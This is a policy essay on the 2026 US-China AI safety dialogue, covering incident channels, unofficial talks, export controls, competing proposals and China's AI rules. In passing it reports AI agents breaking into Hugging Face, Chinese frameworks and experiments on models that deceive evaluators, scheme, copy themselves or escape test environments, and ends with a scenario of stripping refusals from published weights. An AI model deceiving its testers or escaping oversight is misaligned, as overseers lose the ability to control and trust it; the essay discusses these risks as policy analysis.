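The leading country can learn something from talks even if they never produce an agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Without it, she added, they would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

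The more the Americans treat a safety dialogue as a way to find weaknesses, the more reason Beijing has to send people who know little or say little. What China fears is probably easier to learn, because Beijing has less reason to hide it. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says that Chinese participants have raised the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also thinks it is significant that Beijing says the technology is moving faster than even the Chinese government can keep up with.

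Such information is useful when it changes what Washington does. Suppose American officials learned that Chinese laboratories carefully test whether their systems would help someone make a pathogen, but hardly test whether the systems would try to escape human control. The officials could focus a short meeting on loss of control and put more effort into detecting runaway Chinese systems. If neither government knew what the other was doing, as Sheehan points out, each would tend to assume that the other was racing ahead with no precautions, which would make its own precautions harder to justify.

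The Chinese experts who attend talks on AI safety are probably more concerned about it than the people who decide when to release a model. An American delegation could understand those experts' views correctly and still come away with the wrong idea of what Chinese companies do.

### Building contacts before a crisis

Even without an agreement, talks also let officials and experts get to know one another before an emergency. After an AI-driven attack, an official in Washington might have only hours to judge whether Beijing had ordered it. It would help to know whom to call in Beijing and whether that person could understand a technical explanation.

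RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from nuclear history. It finds that earlier contacts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety technology, while a lack of contacts hindered US cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. RAND concludes that some engagement now may be important if Washington wants the option of cooperating on AI safety later. But three countries are a small sample, and Washington and Moscow may have had those contacts partly because they were already willing to cooperate.

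Some of these contacts come from Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts or former officials. In Track I talks, governments speak to each other directly. Edelman attends Track II talks run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He says they let participants try out ideas that either government can later disown. Participants can also discuss details that serving officials don't have time for.

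Track II groups can keep meeting when governments change. The Brookings and Tsinghua group has met during parts of three American presidential terms. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall, two former US officials, describe visiting Shanghai and Beijing to build relationships and look for common ground on loss of control. They write that common cause on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession".

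But participants in unofficial (Track II) talks have no authority to stand down a military unit or shut off a model. Sullivan values these talks but says there is no substitute for governments talking directly. In an emergency, the unofficial contacts would mostly help officials find the right people and interpret what they say.

### What to expect, and when to walk away

People disagree over how much to expect from Beijing partly because they explain the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting differently. Seth Center thought the Chinese officials had chosen to seek geopolitical advantage. Knight and Singer see a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of diplomats interested in chip controls. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the Biden-era effort "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived without agreeing on what the meeting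 was for. A better agenda and different delegations could fix the problems that Hass, Knight and Singer describe, but would do little if Center is right.

Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Beijing has become a better partner since then. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution that now tests models for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers see the same dangers, but weaker evidence that the government does. In their article a month earlier, Singer and Knight had said that China still lacked the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks, and that cooperation is only as valuable as the infrastructure each side brings to it.

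Supporters also disagree about what, if anything, to put in writing. Brundage and Werner want terms that each side can check, while Sullivan expects something as ambitious as nuclear arms control to take years. Knight and Singer want common practices for testing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials and technical experts to exchange best practices without negotiating terms. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Such talks would require little of either side, but leaving out open-source policy would stop the two sides from discussing one of the main ways a dangerous Chinese model could spread.

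Sheehan gives the clearest condition for leaving talks. He says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser chip controls. He reasons that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which nobody will make properly as a half-hearted favour to a rival. Singer also rejects any "chips for safety" deal, as well as a grand bargain to end the competition. Sullivan sets no such condition. Nor do Brundage and Werner, who worry more that the chance for a deal will pass once Beijing fully mobilises its industry behind AI.

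Leaving the talks just because the first few meetings achieve nothing would be a mistake. Hass says progress in the Brookings and Tsinghua talks was "very jagged", with sudden improvements after some meetings that seemed to go nowhere. But without a condition for leaving, officials could use the same observation to justify continuing talks that never improve. Sheehan's condition partly avoids this problem, because American officials can apply it to what the Chinese side asks for without waiting for results. It would be harder to apply to a delegation that discussed safety seriously but also asked for chips.

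## Why the leading power hesitates

Many people in Washington doubt supporters' assumption that the United States would lose little by talking to China. Some would rather negotiate later, when the American lead is larger. Others expect China to gain more from talks than the United States would, however large the lead. This second group often sounds more hostile to talks than it is. Most of its arguments are about agreements to limit AI capability, and many of its members would accept a hotline.

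### Building the lead first

Anthropic makes the fullest case for building the lead first. In May 2026 it urged the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts in the meantime, but thinks their prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". To build that advantage, it wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and deter distillation.

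Part of the argument for keeping the lead is that it could give American companies time to repair their software. If American laboratories made another leap in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview's, Anthropic expects that under its plan China would not have similar models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox web browser, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

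Anthropic also thinks a close race would lead companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. But even if China were two years behind, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing one another, and The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) suggests that the strongest pressure comes from this domestic competition.

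Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade. Anthropic doesn't explain what the United States would offer or threaten.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since explained how the lead relates to slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposes three steps:

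1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside experts the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

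China comes last on this list, but Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restates the third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He applauds the White House for moving towards an incident channel. So he does not object to talking now, and his conditions apply to what the two countries might agree to.

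Amodei would want either strong verification or an agreement so limited that breaking it would not give one side an existential military advantage, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. The biological weapons ban is probably limited enough to meet his condition, because a country that broke it would gain a weapon that could easily infect its own people. A more ambitious "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would need strong verification, since a country that cheated might end up far ahead.

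Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The current lead of six to eight months would not provide that much time, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would. This is probably the best reason for building a lead first, since the United States would then have time to make its own systems safer even if Beijing refused every proposal.

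If American companies slowed down by 18 months to manage risks, they would use up 18 months of their lead, and Washington would have less to bargain with. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead both to buy time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. Those aims conflict once the United States starts to slow down. Washington could avoid the conflict by negotiating first, but then it could not put off negotiating for long.

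Fist, Khan and their colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want the government to help develop verification technology now rather than wait, so that countries could use it without trusting each other. The institute's full report also recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth. The institute isn't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but it treats diplomacy as a way to keep that option open. This makes sense if the preparations take few resources and a crisis might leave no time for them.

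Amodei's own estimates make it hard to argue for waiting to negotiate. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those at Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Yet he expects chip controls and tighter security to widen the American lead over three to five years. If both estimates are right, the danger will come years before the larger lead. His early, narrow agreements partly address this problem, but delaying all negotiation until the lead is large does not.

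Export controls also may not be able to produce so large a lead. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has argued that the controls on AI chips have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept up by getting round the controls, and that those laboratories' executives name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. The executives' complaints are decent evidence that the controls slow China down. But after several years of controls the American lead is still well under a year, so a two-year lead would require much better enforcement than Washington has managed.

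mtslive's *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could slow down without China's agreement. If Chinese laboratories could not overtake American ones, Washington would have no need to coordinate with Beijing on the pace of AI, or to verify anything. But a slower American frontier would not make Chinese models any safer. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related objection to relying on a group of democracies, which is that a biological weapon designed with an AI model would threaten people inside and outside the group. And a very large lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that it could look to Beijing like a closing window.

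### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and the company also asks the government to promote exports of American AI. The Decoder reports that in early June Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering, a few weeks after calling for a larger lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. A company in that position may have less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down.

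Distillation can be both a commercial concern and a threat to national security. Anthropic loses customers to a copied model, which could also give a foreign military or a criminal group abilities sooner than they would otherwise get them. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

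American technology companies have used the race with China for many purposes, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition while testifying about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Other companies have cited China when asking for military contracts or lighter regulation. Anthropic differs somewhat because it also asks for rules that would constrain its own work.

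Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be careful where it gives little evidence. That interest doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong, and the Institute for Progress, which does not sell AI models, also wants a larger lead. Anthropic supports its claim about the benefits of tighter chip controls with estimates of computing power and statements from Chinese executives. It offers neither for its claim that Beijing would engage more productively with a stronger United States, though someone who doubts that claim could still support the chip controls.

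### Objections to limits on capability

Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks "whoever wins AI wins". The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* reports that he has also warned that any effort to regulate AI would help China.

The leading power can reasonably worry that some kinds of limit would erase its lead. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build models above a certain level of capability, and American laboratories had just reached that level while Chinese ones were seven months behind. The American laboratories would have to stop at once, while the Chinese ones could continue for seven months and catch up without anyone breaking the agreement.

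If both sides froze their models today, the United States would keep its lead. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

A limit on how fast AI improves would be better for the leader than a cap on how capable it becomes, and need not favour the country that is behind. Suppose the United States is 8 points ahead on Epoch AI's index, or about seven months at the current pace. If both countries halved their pace, the gap would still be 8 points, but China would need about 14 months to cover it. This works only if the limit slows both countries equally, which is doubtful if Chinese companies can improve faster by copying American models.

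Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, thinks Beijing is trying to exploit Americans' fear of AI. In a National Review piece quoted by The Week, she wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". She mainly worries that the United States will restrict itself, which it could do without speaking to China. An agreement that also slowed China would answer part of her objection.

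The United States might well slow its own AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. If Congress responds with restrictions, American companies will be better off if Chinese companies face similar ones. So Cammack's fear of a one-sided slowdown is also a reason to negotiate, provided Washington can tell whether China is complying.

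Many sceptics doubt that an agreement would bind both countries equally. An American company would find it hard to break one in secret, because it has to deal with courts, journalists, Congress and its own staff. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. A company that employs such people could expect some of them to report a forbidden project. A Chinese employee who did the same would run a far greater personal risk, so the same terms could bind the United States more tightly.

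The record of nuclear arms control gives this objection some support. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended it. China has rejected talks about its nuclear weapons while rapidly building more of them. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) blames much of the present situation on Moscow and Beijing, and adds that both have turned down American offers of restraint on subjects where they had asked for it, including missile defence.

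Albertson still wants a new treaty with Russia. He would build it around inspections and information sharing instead of limits on the number of weapons. Inspections are useful even to a government that expects the other side to cheat, because they make cheating harder to hide. But inspections need the other side's continuing consent, and Russia showed with New START that it could withdraw that consent when it wanted to.

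Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the company Gladstone AI and advise US officials on AI risk, are more pessimistic about treaties. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris calls a US-China treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also says the technology to confidently verify that China had stopped does not yet exist. But he expects that a deadly AI accident will eventually bring Trump and Xi together to negotiate an emergency slowdown. If he is right, the two countries should work on verification now, since they would have little time to invent it after the accident.

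Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, the two countries might agree that a model that passes a certain test of hacking ability must not be released until its developer adds safeguards. Her proposal answers the objection that Beijing is untrustworthy, but the agreement would depend heavily on inspection, because each side would need to find out whether the other's model had passed the test.

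When inspection is impossible, the safest agreements are those that do little harm if the other side breaks them. If China failed to report an incident through the new channel, the United States would know about as little as it did before the channel existed. It would be worse off only if American officials had taken Beijing's silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

### Objections to talking at all

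The objections so far are mostly irrelevant to the 2026 dialogue. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel would restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them. Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) also argues that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down.

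Chris McGuire also sees some use in the dialogue, though he doubts that the two countries can go much further. Someone who shares his doubts needs a separate reason to reject a hotline.

One reason the United States may hesitate is that Beijing may use the meetings to ask for chips. Before the September summit, the Americans wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, information about threats and distillation, while China wanted looser export controls, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. An American official who badly wanted an agreement to announce might be tempted to offer chips in return.

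So far, though, Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip controls without needing AI talks to do so. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, well before the two governments set up the dialogue. In November 2026 his administration tightened the controls while preparing for the next round of talks. The danger remains, because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. The Korea Times article argues that the talks must stay separate from the economic contest and should aim only to show each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it. With the present negotiators, keeping them separate depends mostly on Bessent's discipline.

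Seth Center's experience in Geneva is the best evidence for the worry about Beijing's motives. He told WVIA that the Chinese side chose not to take AI risk seriously and followed its "standard diplomatic playbook".

Center thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that China's leaders speak more openly about safety, and that having several capable models has made China more confident. He does not say whether this confidence makes cooperation easier. A government that no longer fears being shut out of AI may be more willing to discuss its dangers, or it may see less reason to help a worried rival.

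Center also describes how Beijing might exploit American caution. Beijing has heard the heads of the best American AI companies say that their systems may be unsafe and that the industry should slow down. If Beijing takes safety seriously, this is a warning for its own companies, which are only a few months behind. But it may prefer to let the Americans struggle with the problem while Chinese companies keep selling their models worldwide. Refusing to talk would not prevent this, since American companies would have the same doubts about their systems either way. Talks would at least let American officials ask what Chinese developers were doing about the same dangers.

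Sceptics may also worry that talks confer status on China. Regular meetings between two chairmen present it as the one other country that matters in AI, and Bessent described the parties as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". This could help Beijing persuade governments that are choosing between American and Chinese technology. But China's models have probably raised its standing far more than any meeting could, and Beijing does not seem to value the status much, since it still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

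A related fear is that friendly meetings would weaken American support for competing with China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get almost anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. If the public and Congress came to see China as a partner on safety, they might be less willing to back export controls or fund military AI. The October poll does not show whether this would happen, because people can want AI to develop more slowly and still want their own country to lead. The administration's recent behaviour is better evidence, since it tightened chip controls within a week of Bessent's speech in favour of the dialogue. Talks do not seem to have weakened its own willingness to compete.

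Hostile language can also make cooperation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats. Falcucci concedes that Amodei may be right about the threat and that his case for export controls may be sound, but argues that opening a proposal for cooperation with them leaves politicians less room to cooperate.

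Despite what he saw in Geneva, Center does not recommend staying away from talks. He thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI down is unlikely, but the two countries might cooperate in small areas where both face specific national security risks. He advises American negotiators to keep their expectations low, have a formula ready to "test, press and verify" China on anything it agrees to, and remember that the United States must lead in every part of AI.

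He does not explain the formula in detail, but American officials could easily apply it through the incident channel. They could start by telling Beijing about a minor incident at an American laboratory and seeing whether it reported anything in return. If it did not, they could raise the matter with more senior Chinese officials. The most informative check would involve an incident in China that American intelligence had already discovered. If Beijing reported it accurately without knowing that Washington knew, that would be some reason to believe its later reports. If Beijing stayed silent, the United States would have found that out before relying on the channel for anything important.

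## How the talks look from Beijing

American sceptics suspect that Beijing would use safety talks to catch up. Many Chinese analysts suspect that Washington would use them to stay ahead.

### Why the country behind distrusts the leader's proposals

A freeze or an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead, so both look bad to Beijing. A ceiling on capability would let Chinese laboratories catch up, but they would need chips to reach it, and Washington could tighten its export controls the day after signing.

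Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand in China, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. So even if Beijing took the dangers of AI seriously, a Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask for guarantees about chips. The American negotiators might well conclude that Beijing only wanted chips, and Sheehan says they should leave the talks in that case.

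Some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in Track II talks, reported this view in May 2026.

The record on AI fits the claim only loosely. The Biden administration sought talks while restricting chip sales, and the Trump administration did the same in November 2026, so Washington has mostly negotiated and applied pressure at the same time. Its interest in talks also revived after Mythos Preview, an American advance that if anything lengthened the lead. Geopolitechs argues that the narrowing gap still mattered, because Washington expected China to have a similar model before long. If the United States began reviewing its most powerful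 models before release, it would want China to do the same so that it wasn't the only one slowing down. This is partly what the suspicious observers believe, though wanting China to follow the same rules is different from wanting to hold it back.

Chinese analysts also worry about inspection. A foreign evaluator may need a model's training data, weights and code to check what it can do, and some experts fear that joint testing would become a way to spy on Chinese companies. Others doubt that an agreement would survive American politics. Congress or a later president could abandon it, and might then use whatever China had conceded as evidence that China was breaking the rules.

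### The official position

In June 2026, President Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In July, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

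In the same speech, Xi argued that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. This offer appeals to countries that can't afford American models, and it wins users for Chinese companies.

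The Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel. But according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said it should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Some Chinese analysts think that moving too quickly towards a two-country arrangement would make it harder for China to present itself as a voice for developing countries.

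It is unclear whether Beijing has ruled out a slowdown. On 14 September, Reuters asked the ministry about the calls to slow frontier development and about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government has rejected calls for a slower pace and sees them as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

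Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, reads the ministry's reply more narrowly. He told The Indian Express that the spokesman objected to how Amodei had framed the issue and took no position on any particular way of pacing AI. Amodei had combined his proposal with blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation, so Beijing could hardly endorse the proposal without appearing to accept those measures. Beijing might respond differently to a slowdown proposed without the chip controls, though no official has suggested that it would.

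### What Chinese experts propose

Liu Chong has made one of the more detailed Chinese proposals for the dialogue. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. He is not speaking for the government, but an analyst in his position is unlikely to propose something the ministry finds unacceptable. The South Korean news agency Newspim reported his proposal on 30 September 2026, days after the Washington summit, citing the South China Morning Post.

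Liu wants the two countries to begin with a shared vocabulary for AI risk, one that officials, companies and researchers could all use. They would need common answers to questions such as these:

- How autonomously can a system behave before its autonomy becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow down or stop training because the risk has grown?

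He prefers graded responses, which the two countries would strengthen as a risk grew, to fixed "red lines", because the technology changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. The countries would not have to share model weights or core technology, or adopt the same industrial policy, and they would maintain this minimum cooperation even if their competition intensified.

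This would require little of the United States, and an incident channel needs something like it, since officials can't report "incidents" without agreeing on what the word means. The third question also implies that a developer may sometimes have to stop training, even though Beijing dislikes calls for a general slowdown. But graded responses are easier to evade than a fixed line. A government that didn't want to act could say that the risk had not yet reached the next level, and the other side would struggle to prove otherwise.

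Other parts of the proposal suit China. Liu says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of the best American models are closed. He also wants mature safety techniques to be available to all countries as a public good. There are decent safety reasons for both, but the country that is behind would gain more from them.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, criticises both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that Washington was narrowing the room for cooperation by treating China only as a rival. In September, Xiao added in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and had left the United States to shape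 much of it.

Her own agenda starts with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where she thinks early cooperation is most promising. She also wants a regular technical working group and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. To make this politically possible, she advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite with its November chip rule, though no public evidence links the rule to the apparent delay of the next round.

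Eric Xu of Huawei said that American companies have so much computing power that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers "cannot". He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "feel the risks" too, while balancing development against risk. This is milder than the claim sometimes attributed to him, that Chinese models are too weak to pose a systemic risk.

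Xu describes what developers have experienced, but that doesn't show their models are harmless. Speeding up to learn about a danger also makes little sense when the developers ahead are already publishing what went wrong. Huawei also stands to gain from faster development, since it would sell much of the equipment required.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, also opposes slowing down. "Development is the main thing", he told a forum in Hong Kong, according to an early December report by the Russian outlet SIA. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

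That exception covers much of what American researchers mean by loss of control, so Gao may disagree with them less than he appears to. They differ over timing. A developer might not discover that a system changes its goals until after building it, and a rule aimed at such systems would then come too late unless it also required tests during training.

### What Beijing fears most

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI on 13 September 2026. He warned that the technology could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's grip on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). The essay doesn't mention human extinction, as the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Chen's main concern was that people would use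 deepfakes and influence operations to damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks that make it easier to steal sensitive personal data.

A demonstration that month combined the two. Researchers at Calif, a California security company, used AI tools to build an attack that could take over an account within seconds on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on. The victim would see only an incoming call from a known contact. An attacker could presumably use such accounts to collect private messages and spread false ones under trusted names. WeChat's owner, Tencent, fixed the flaw quickly after Calif reported it. Thorbecke takes this as a hopeful sign for cooperation across borders, though cooperation is much easier for two companies fixing one flaw than for two governments.

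In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, American researchers worry more about the AI systems themselves, asking whether models could learn to deceive people or act beyond their instructions once connected to tools. The Chinese participants mostly raise existing problems, such as chip restrictions, the rules for registering models and copyright in training data. Some also ask why the United States, which has no basic federal law on AI, should lead the conversation about safety. The Americans reply that state laws and existing federal rules already apply.

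Kyle Chan of Brookings traces part of the difference to what each country wants from AI. According to the summary of his interview in Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, the United States prioritises superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most tasks, while China concentrates on practical uses such as easing labour shortages. A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories and offices is more likely to worry about who uses it than about what it might do on its own.

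The Chinese public also seems more relaxed about AI. In a KPMG survey that Lawfare cites, 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. People in China may be more careful about criticising a technology that their government promotes, but the difference is large.

Xi has spoken publicly of losing control of AI, while Trump has called warnings about it a "sick conspiracy". The contrast is sharper between the American researchers who lead the public debate and Chen's ministry than between the two governments. Both governments worry about criminals and terrorists using AI, which probably explains why Bessent and Xiao each want to discuss it.

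### What China requires of its developers

China's binding AI rules mostly apply when a company offers a service to the public. Warnings about models that escape or deceive their developers appear mainly in nonbinding documents. The table draws on Zhao's account in The Indian Express and the Reuters report in The Standard.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding | Training data, labelling of that data and algorithms, for companies that serve the public in mainland China |
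| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Self-improvement, deceiving evaluators, escaping test environments |
| Practice guide on deploying and using AI agents (July) | Guidance | Secure use of agents |
| Practice guide on developing agent systems | Draft guidance, open for comment from 18 September | Secure design of agents |
| National standard on AI agent safety | Mandatory once adopted, still a draft | Safety of agents |

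Under the binding rules, some companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a service. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind it. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label what the AI generates.

Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It lists three of the dangers that most concern American researchers: recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their testers, and models that break out of their test environment. It calls for developers to check for safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe those checks.

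Amodei has proposed embedding evaluators in laboratories while the laboratories train models, with checkpoints when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, but his proposal is not American law. People in both countries can describe the problem in detail, but neither country requires an independent outsider to stay inside a laboratory while it trains its most capable models.

The Chinese system has two further gaps. A company that used a powerful model only internally would apparently fall outside the rules on public services. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service either, which is important because several leading Chinese companies publish theirs.

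### How sincere the concern is

The evidence that Beijing is being tactical comes mainly from its diplomacy. A participant on the Biden administration's side recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the American proposal for talks "a cold shoulder". Beijing changed its mind after realising that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that talks had little downside. At Geneva, its delegation talked about export controls. This account comes from one side of a failed effort, but it is consistent with Xiao's complaint that Beijing still has no clear agenda.

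Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of progress that the framework warns about. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American companies are also pursuing this progress while warning about it, so the Chinese companies' efforts are better evidence that competition is strong in both countries than that the Chinese warnings are false.

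China's strongest warnings about AI have mostly come from sources other than diplomats speaking to foreigners, which suggests that the concern is more than a diplomatic tactic. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

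Chinese researchers have also done technical work that would be odd if China's concern about AI safety were a bluff. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in February 2026, describes experiments on whether models scheme against their users and whether they copy themselves when resources are scarce. It also examines agents that change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce these dangers. The earlier version of TC260's framework is similar evidence about policy advisers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a comprehensive statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

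Many Chinese researchers and advisers therefore seem sincerely concerned about AI safety, as does the government where misuse and political stability are at stake. There is much less evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of AI enough to slow its development. A government can also be worried about a danger and still try to shift the burden of reducing it onto its rival.

The mandatory standard on AI agents will be a better guide to Beijing's priorities than further speeches, because complying with it would require money and time from Chinese companies. If the final version makes them test agents for the ability to escape before using them internally or publishing their weights, Beijing will have put a safety rule ahead of catching up. If it applies only to services already on sale, China's binding rules will still not cover the stage at which a model might first escape.

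## Whether a lagging state can cause an AI catastrophe

The American case for talks depends heavily on the claim that China could cause an AI catastrophe while still trailing the United States. This might happen in four main ways. A Chinese company could publish a model with a dangerous ability, deploy an unsafe system without testing it properly, or let someone steal its model. The Chinese military could also adopt unreliable AI in a hurry to catch up.

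A lag of six to eight months affects some of these dangers differently from others. Some begin at a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the twentieth best, so a lag only delays the danger. Other dangers, such as hacking, depend on how the model compares with what defenders have, so a lag can reduce them as well as delay them.

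### Publishing a dangerous ability

A company trains a model to program well, which also makes it useful for hacking because the two share many skills. The company trains it to refuse harmful requests and publishes the weights. Someone downloads them, removes the refusals and runs the model on private or rented chips, where the company can't see or stop an attack.

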